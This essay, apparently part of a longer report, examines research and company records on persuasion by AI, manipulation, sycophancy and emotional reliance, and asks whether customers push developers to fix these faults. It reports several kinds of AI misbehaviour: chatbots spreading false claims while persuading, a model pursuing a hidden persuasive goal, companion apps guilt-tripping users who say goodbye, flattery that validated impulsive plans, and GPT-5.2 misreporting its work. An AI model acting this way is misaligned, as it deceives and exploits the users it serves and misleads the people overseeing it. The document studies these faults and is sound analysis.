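Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasive AI models were in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Their paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later appeared in *Science*. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

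persuasive effect = average final agreement after a persuasive conversation − average final agreement without one

Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive when their post-training was the same. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added about 1.6 points. But among models with their developers' own post-training, which is what customers buy, size had no reliable effect.

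The clearest comparison between releases involves two versions of GPT-4o that are probably the same size. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Persuasiveness rises by 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, so a developer would need about 160 times as much to gain 3.5 points from size alone. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained with several times as much computing power.

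Training a model specifically to persuade also made it more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict how much each of at least 12 candidate replies would change a person's mind, then used the reply it scored highest. This added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 points for commercial ones. It also made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added about 0.4 points.

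Instructions affected persuasiveness more than tailoring did. When the researchers told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told them only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to use moral appeals or sympathetic listening worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive.

### More claims and more false ones

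How persuasive facts are seems to depend largely on how many there are. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They also had a model with web access check the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It judged 81% accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

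The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the one from seven months earlier, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. GPT-4.5 also made a larger share of inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

The newer GPT-4o was less accurate when asked for facts. It made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. These averages imply at least nine false claims per conversation when it was asked for facts and about two otherwise.

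The false claims probably did not cause the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but the model did not become significantly more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to make a persuasive model more truthful without making it less persuasive. Whether customers would push for that depends on whether anyone notices the false claims.

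Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that people mostly don't notice false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Some models in this study were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so persuasive models need not be inaccurate. But the people they persuade cannot be expected to push developers towards accuracy.

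The customer paying for a persuasive chatbot may also have little reason to complain when it misleads people. That customer could be a political campaign or a fundraiser, which gets the persuasion it paid for while somebody else is misled. A campaign might still worry about a scandal over false claims.

### Debaters, canvassers and newer models

The 2026 study compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance, and the best performers won prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much opinions shifted on average, compared with those of people who chatted about a neutral subject.

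| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the models to human writing speed and reply length, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

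The advantage also held for behaviour in a separate experiment, where Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and Claude by 21p.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new donation decision. A single conversation may therefore matter little in the long run. Daily conversations with a chatbot could have a different effect, but the study did not test that.

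*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) comes closer to comparing releases. Its two experiments, in August and November 2025, had 19,145 participants in all. In August the chatbots were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. On immigration, they raised the share of people who took their side by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video.

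The two experiments had different designs, so their results are not directly comparable. But both included xAI's Grok 4, so the table makes a rough comparison by dividing each model's effect on opinions about the US minimum wage by Grok 4's effect in the same experiment.

| Company | Model in August | Effect relative to Grok 4 | Model in November | Effect relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
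| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | GPT-5 | 1.36 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.11 | Gemini 3 | 1.27 |

All three ratios rose, which suggests that newer models are more persuasive, but the evidence is weak. The ratios have standard errors of roughly 0.1 to 0.25. They also share a denominator, so a result for Grok 4 that was low by chance in November would have raised all three. In August the chatbots argued only against a higher minimum wage, while in November they argued against whatever the participant believed. The Google models belong to different classes, since Flash is the company's smaller, faster line.

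Such rankings also depend on the instructions the models are given. Asking for facts and evidence made Claude slightly more persuasive in both experiments but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. With a plain instruction, GPT-5 was as persuasive as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its best. Chen and colleagues also found that urging people to take a concrete action was clearly associated with persuasion, but citing sources and numbers was not. This conflicts with the idea that facts persuade mainly by their quantity, though neither study randomly varied the number of claims on its own.

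The models almost never refused to argue the side they were assigned. In August they agreed in every conversation, and in November Chen and colleagues identified one refusal, by Claude. Developers evidently treat political argument as a legitimate use of their products. Persuasive ability has probably grown across releases, but some customers want it, so its growth is not evidence that the market has failed to correct a fault.

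### Manipulation that nobody asked for

A test of whether a model manipulates people unprompted has to give it an opportunity to do so without telling it to. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind partly did this in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one answer. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal but no techniques, and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read information cards that favoured one side.

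The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and, separately, how far participants changed their beliefs and behaviour. More frequent manipulation was not consistently accompanied by larger changes. A company could therefore halve the rate of manipulative remarks without halving the number of people who change their minds, or the reverse. Results also differed between topics and countries, so progress on financial questions in the US might not carry over to health questions in India.

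Even in the milder condition, the chatbot had a secret goal, which it wouldn't have in ordinary use. That condition is more like a chatbot that a business has set up to sell something. Akbulut and colleagues tested only one model, so their results don't show a trend, but later Gemini releases can be compared against them.

Comparing releases would also require more than one kind of task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that a model may rank badly on one task and well on another. A developer that tested two releases on a single scenario could easily mistake a quirk of that scenario for progress. The paper's most extreme rates appeared only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation, which instructions in commercial products typically don't do.

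*DarkBench* (2025) tests for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own interests. These include sycophancy and tactics for keeping users engaged. *DarkBench* acknowledges that its choice of patterns may reflect its creators' assumptions about how a chatbot should treat people. Judges can disagree about whether friendly conversation is a retention tactic or good manners.

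An overall score on such a benchmark can also mislead, because it improves when a developer cuts flattery, even if the model does just as much to prolong conversations. Measuring change in that behavior requires comparing the retention score separately, on the same prompts, from one release to the next.

DarkBench tests single exchanges, but manipulation may build up over a conversation. *CogManip* (2026) is a newer benchmark that tests multi-turn conversations. This evidence does not show whether unprompted manipulation has become rarer or more common in commercial models. The market-correction view predicts that it should persist, but the lack of repeated measurements is not evidence for that prediction.

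### When the user says goodbye

Retention tactics are easiest to recognise when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) tested how six apps that offer an artificial friend or partner, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, respond at that moment. A GPT model played the user and said it was leaving after the companion's fourth reply. The researchers collected 200 answers to this goodbye from each app, and two people sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

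One type appeals to curiosity or the fear of missing out. In an invented example, the companion answers a goodbye by mentioning a secret it was about to share. Another type tries to make the user feel guilty by implying that leaving will hurt the companion. Some companions press the user with questions that seem to require a reply, and others ignore the goodbye and keep talking.

The test suits this fault well, because a user who says goodbye has made their wishes clear. Deciding whether a reply is manipulative still takes some judgement, since a human friend might also say "already?" innocently. The simulated user had exchanged only a few messages with the companion, so the test does not show how an app responds to someone who has talked to it for months.

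Companion apps are the most likely to use the tactic, because they sell company and may earn more from longer visits. An office assistant that begged users not to leave would annoy them and waste their employer's money. Results for companion apps therefore can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The study also describes the apps at only one time, so it can't show whether their makers later reduced the tactic.

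The test would be easy to repeat. With 200 goodbyes per release, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, small enough to detect a large change.

OpenAI has added at least one feature to ChatGPT that discourages prolonged use, by encouraging teenagers to take a break after an extended period. This is hard to explain as an attempt to maximise time in the app, though teenagers' safety attracts particular public attention.

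### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

The longest series of measurements in this area concerns emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. OpenAI had seen the risk by August 2024, when *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024) quoted GPT-4o's system card as reporting that some early testers used language suggesting they were forming connections with the model.

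OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model of 15 August 2025 with an update released on 3 October. A grading model checked whether each response broke OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance. The failure rate fell from 49.3% to 2.4%. On a second test, about users who might be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, it fell from 72.7% to 7.4%.

These falls of 95% and 90% probably overstate the improvement, because OpenAI again built the tests around its existing models' failures. OpenAI estimated more broadly that the update reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39–52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The experts compared a different pair of models, so their figure can't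 be used to correct OpenAI's. Still, the improvement was large on every measure, including the experts' own judgement.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. That would be 1.5 million people for every billion weekly users. This estimate measures how many people are attached, whereas the failure rates measure how many replies break a policy, and a chatbot could become the centre of someone's life through kind, patient replies that break none.

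OpenAI later reported a further improvement with GPT-5.2, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. It then switched from grading one response in a fixed conversation to having a model play a difficult user over a long exchange and grading every reply. The new test is more realistic because dependence develops over time, but its rates cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones.

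OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the versions released in ChatGPT that August, gives results for six models on the new test. The table shows these results converted to failure rates.

| Model in ChatGPT | Replies that encouraged reliance | Replies that mishandled signs of delusion or mania |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.2% | 1.9% |
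| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.5% | 2.3% |

Failure rates for emotional reliance rise and fall across releases without a clear trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model is largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant and that its rise in reliance failures is not statistically significant. OpenAI also found no significant difference on this test between GPT-5.6 Sol and the June update, although Sol's rate was more than three times as high. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses of this kind in online trials before each release.

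The difference may lack significance more because the test was small than because the failure rate was stable. If OpenAI used the usual 5% threshold and compared independent replies, a difference between 1.1% and 3.9% would be significant with about 240 replies from each model. The test must therefore provide less information than 240 independent replies per model would, perhaps because replies within one conversation tend to resemble each other. It could easily miss a doubling of the failure rate.

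Such a change could matter to people who have long conversations with ChatGPT. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 20% chance of containing at least one failure at a rate of 1.1% per reply, and a 55% chance at 3.9%. The true figures for this test are probably lower because failures cluster, and those for ordinary users should be lower still because OpenAI designed the simulated users to be difficult.

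Results for teenagers were also flat at first. On OpenAI's stricter test for users under 18, the emotional reliance failure rate was 6.3% for the June update and 7.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the same two releases, the failure rate on questions about eating disorders fell from 36.5% to 19.2%. Reliance had less room to improve, but it was the only one of the six categories in which Sol did worse than the June update.

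Progress resumed with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated conversations about reliance and mental health, and in all six tests for teenagers. OpenAI had built the protections for teenagers into Astra's post-training. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna did better than their predecessors on reliance among teenagers but did not differ significantly from them in the simulated conversations, so their users may have seen less of the improvement.

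### Two updates, opposite patterns

OpenAI sometimes measures emotional reliance and factual errors in the same update, which allows a direct check of the predicted split between faults that might hold people's attention and faults that annoy them. The October 2025 update contradicts the prediction. Reliance failures on the difficult cases almost disappeared, while wrong answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 49% to 52%.

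The August 2026 update looks much more like the predicted split. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, one drawn from errors that users had flagged. Its reliance failures did not fall, but only a few per cent of replies failed the reliance test by then, so there was much less room for improvement.

Together, the updates suggest that OpenAI makes large gains on whichever fault it is working on. Its default model still failed about half of the difficult reliance cases a year after the GPT-4o system card described the risk. Seven weeks later, after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, the updated model failed almost none of them. The speed of the fix makes it unlikely that the fault persisted because it was technically hard to remove. Either OpenAI had given it little priority, or it had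 not known how common the fault was until it built a test.

ChatGPT also handled users' delusions much better after the October update, and Anthropic's behavioural audit, described earlier, found a similar improvement with Claude 4.5. Encouraging a delusion can feel like support to the person who has it, so users might well reward this fault. Both results come from the developers' own tests, but improvements this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies leave such faults alone.

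## What users reward and why developers made corrections

OpenAI made quick progress on emotional reliance once it worked on the problem, which suggests that much depends on why developers choose to work on some faults and not others. According to the market-correction view, customers drive that choice. Customers can influence it only through signals that reach the developer, and several of these signals can encourage a fault as easily as discourage it.

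### From a click to the next release

ChatGPT users can rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or pick the better of two responses shown side by side. They also decide whether to return and whether to renew a subscription. OpenAI can train models directly on the ratings and comparisons, combined with other reward signals such as whether an answer is correct. Return visits and revenue affect models less directly, by influencing which version managers release and which projects they fund.

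Users rate a response by how it strikes them at the time, so they may give a thumbs-up to a confident false answer. They are also more likely to rate advice highly when it takes their side in a quarrel. Developers learn even less from cancellations, because they can't tell whether a subscriber left over flattery or the price.

The Wall Street Journal described how such signals shaped GPT-4o in an article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of responses, collecting millions of these choices a day through ChatGPT. Early versions trained heavily on them improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare models. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.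 Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

Customers' preferences clearly did reach the model, then, but they had little effect on its skill. How much they affect its behaviour depends on the weight the developer gives them. Suppose the total reward for a response is

reward = *w* × (score from the developer's main signal) + (1 − *w*) × (score from user ratings)

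In an invented example, a frank reply to a bad business plan gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.6 from users, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight *w* = 0.8 and the user score has the rest, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.66. If *w* is 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Lowering *w* below 0.6 is enough to make the flattering reply win, even if nobody at the company wants flattery.

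### The April 2025 update

An April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Another was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

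OpenAI found that, besides praising people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison's *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"* quotes a reply in which the model praised a Reddit user's joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius.

OpenAI's checks before the release mostly favoured the update.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of behaviour and skill | Generally good |
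| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy of this version, known internally as HH. Four employees said that trial users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily. By then, return rates had become an important measure for the product team. The two accounts differ on the warning, but OpenAI agrees that it released the update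 because of the positive signals from users and that this was the wrong call.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was far too flattering. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This quick reversal is a particularly clear example of customer complaints leading a developer to correct a model.

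It is less clear why the trial misled OpenAI so badly. People in a trial judge one response or one comparison at a time, and praise that is pleasant once may be irritating by the twentieth reply. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Averages can also hide a minority's strong dislike. If 60 users in 100 like an update slightly and ten hate it, the trial looks like a success, even though those ten are the people who will post about it.

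The complaints worked in part, and without any visible loss of business, since OpenAI mentions no departing customers in either account. OpenAI went back to its late-March version, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding, so customers who valued those gains also got the flattery.

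The people most affected may not have been the ones complaining. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. OpenAI took these emails as a warning, though a company looking for dissatisfied customers could easily mistake them for praise. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

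Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. Until then it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

The new policy still left OpenAI a lot of discretion. GPT-5.2, released that December, misreported its work more often than GPT-5.1 on two of OpenAI's three tests with deliberate obstacles. According to the Journal, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay the model to improve it, though the improvements they wanted may not have been about misreporting.

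### Customers who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that the new model was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In its later retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) explains that these subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Some of them may have wanted the warmth without the flattery.

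Commercial pressure then increased. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The update that nearly eliminated reliance failures on OpenAI's tests came out the same month. The company was trying to make ChatGPT both safer for vulnerable people and more attractive to everyone, with a numerical target for each.

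In December Altman went further and declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. In a memo, he called for "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped to make GPT-4o so flattering. The Journal reports that he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman said that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. OpenAI's current results for emotional reliance start with GPT-5.3 Instant, which came after the memo, so they cannot show whether the change made the problem worse.

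OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates how popular it was among people who could use it. Only subscribers paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Journal article republished by To Vima. If one user in 20 paid that much, 0.1% of all users would have been 2% of those with access.

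Even so, the protests were intense. Some users tried to build their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping the model partly because they found its potential for harm hard to contain. The retirement went against the wishes of some of OpenAI's most loyal customers, but there were so few of them that it probably cost the company little. Those customers did get part of what they wanted. OpenAI writes that their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is.

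### Do people want flattery, or more of it?

GPT-4o had both admirers and critics, so its history does not show what the typical user wants. Two sets of experiments measured this, and their results seem to contradict each other.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions were endorsed became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the responses more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve sycophancy.

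In the experiment on decisions described earlier, Conlon and Schwardmann had people talk to either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one again. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, one of these choices determined which chatbot they got later, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

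| | Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A personal conflict | Ten set decisions |
| Less sycophantic chatbot | Treated the user's actions as unjustified | Imitated ChatGPT |
| More sycophantic chatbot | Treated the user's actions as justified | Also helped users feel confident in their leaning |
| Rating of the more sycophantic one | Quality 9% higher | Usefulness 0.07 points lower, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
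| Wish to use it again | 13% higher | Chosen 1.5 percentage points less often |

The less sycophantic chatbots were very different. According to a preprint of the first study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it is not surprising that people preferred the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

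Their sycophantic chatbot, on the other hand, endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. This makes it roughly comparable to the *ordinary* chatbot in the other study. Cheng and colleagues thus found that people prefer the usual amount of flattery to harsh disapproval, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that they don't want more than the usual amount. Both results would follow if satisfaction rises with flattery up to some point and then falls:

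satisfaction = maximum − *b* × (flattery − preferred level)²

Under this formula, being three steps too harsh reduces satisfaction nine times as much as being one step too flattering. That would fit both the direction and the size of the effects. The drop of 0.07 points is only about 2% of the average usefulness rating, and the difference in repeat choices is significant only at the 10% level. The model made a larger difference, as participants rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o and chose it again 5.6 percentage points more often.

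Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already provide the level of sycophancy that users prefer. If so, customers would keep developers from adding flattery but give them no reason to remove it. This is consistent with the flat trend described earlier across 54 models, which is much less alarming than a steady rise but is not a correction.

The tasks could also explain the difference. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could earn a bonus for a good decision, so empty encouragement might cost them money. People asking about a quarrel with a friend have no such bonus to lose, and being told they were right may be a large part of what they like about the answer. People might therefore want much more flattery about their relationships than about their investments. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by letting people with personal conflicts choose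 between an ordinary chatbot and a more flattering one.

OpenAI's trial of the April update is the closest real-world equivalent to that test. HH was even more flattering than the March version, yet people preferred it and came back more often. Either people prefer more flattery in everyday conversation than Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest, or HH's other improvements outweighed its flattery. The trial cannot show which, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

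### Who pays, and for what

The way a developer charges affects which faults are profitable. In an invented example, an hour of conversation costs the developer 10 cents in computing. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who talks for 30 hours instead of 10 costs the developer an extra $2, so longer conversations are profitable only if they make people more likely to renew. If the developer instead earns 15 cents an hour from advertisements, the same 20 extra hours earn it $1 after computing costs. Advertising gives a developer a direct reason to prolong conversations, as it gave social media companies a reason to prolong use.

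Altman's code red postponed OpenAI's work on advertising in late 2025 so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI's immediate need was to keep people from switching to Google. It could try to do that by making ChatGPT more accurate or more flattering, and Altman's instruction to use more user signals and reach the top of LM Arena could have led to either.

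Businesses that buy models for programming or office work can compare the output with what they asked for, and they have little use for praise. These customers also bring in a lot of revenue. The Journal reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had moved slightly ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients. By the following August, Anthropic's reported annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). Much of Anthropic's growth came from its coding agent, Claude Code. A developer can evidently prosper by selling correct work and does not have to rely on keeping consumers attached.

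But not every business customer wants a restrained model. Replika, an app that offers artificial friends, was built on OpenAI's technology in 2020. Its business depended on users' attachment to their companions, and many users fell in love with them. OpenAI staff argued over whether to allow this, and the two companies eventually parted ways.

Flattery can fall even when a developer doesn't depend on business customers. Open praise fell sharply with GPT-5, when OpenAI still depended largely on consumers for its success. However, Klem and Peters found more validation in Anthropic's consumer app than in its developer interface. The type of customer seems to affect how a product behaves without determining whether its maker corrects a fault.

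### The press, the courts and regulators

News coverage also put pressure on developers. The April update quickly became a news story, and by 30 April several journalists had contacted Willison about it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis, which OpenAI maintains is unsettled. They still badly damaged OpenAI's reputation, and many people who read about them would never have noticed the fault in their own conversations.

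The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his own life, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. By November it faced five wrongful-death suits. By February 2026 a California judge had combined thirteen suits over harm to ChatGPT users into one case, as Keegan reports in *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control*. Lawsuits make the seller pay for harm the buyer could not foresee. In this they resemble the liability rule in the credence-goods experiments described earlier, which worked where reputation and competition did not.

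Government action came too late to explain improvements made in 2025. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, in an inquiry that began that summer. California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, not over flattery. These actions may affect later models, since Anthropic has warned that the federal inquiry could change how it designs them, according to Axios.

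### Principles that existed before the pressure

When OpenAI released the April update, its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already told the assistant not to flatter users. Fortune noted that the model's new personality conflicted with this rule. OpenAI's release process tested how users rated the model but not whether it flattered them.

OpenAI also changed other commitments. Ten days before the update, it removed mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before a release, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*. In 2021, after the debate over Replika, it had banned developers from using its models for adult content, but in October 2025 Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. That may be a reasonable decision about adults' freedom, but it also shows that a company can set aside a principle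 when it is under pressure to attract users.

Anthropic has the better claim to have acted on principle, because it developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, long before the public outcry. But its largest reported fall in flattery came about three years later, with the Claude 4.5 models in late 2025, so having a test was evidently not enough to produce a large improvement sooner. Anthropic may have lacked a good training method, or it may have made the problem a higher priority after seeing what happened to OpenAI.

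The order of events rules out some causes for each correction, although it can't prove any of the others.

| Correction | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Staff doubts, then a weekend of user complaints |
| GPT-5 flatters less than GPT-4o | August 2025 | User complaints and press coverage, but not the Raine lawsuit |
| ChatGPT update on reliance and delusions | October 2025 | Press coverage and the Raine lawsuit |
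| Claude 4.5 models flatter less | Late 2025 | Anthropic's own test and the scandal at OpenAI |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o | February 2026 | Lawsuits, and protests by users who wanted to keep it |
| Opus 4.7 flatters less on relationships | April 2026 | Anthropic's study of its users' conversations |

OpenAI's three corrections in 2025 all came after public pressure, but some of the research behind them came earlier. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. They found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but it gave OpenAI a reason to look into the problem before the complaints began. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, told Hill and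 Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was foreseen."

Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of a developer making a correction without a scandal over its own product. Most users who received flattering relationship advice from earlier Claude models probably did not complain, since people tend to like such advice. But by then a support group had collected 250 cases of people harmed by chatbots, nearly all involving ChatGPT, so Anthropic could learn from a competitor's experience.
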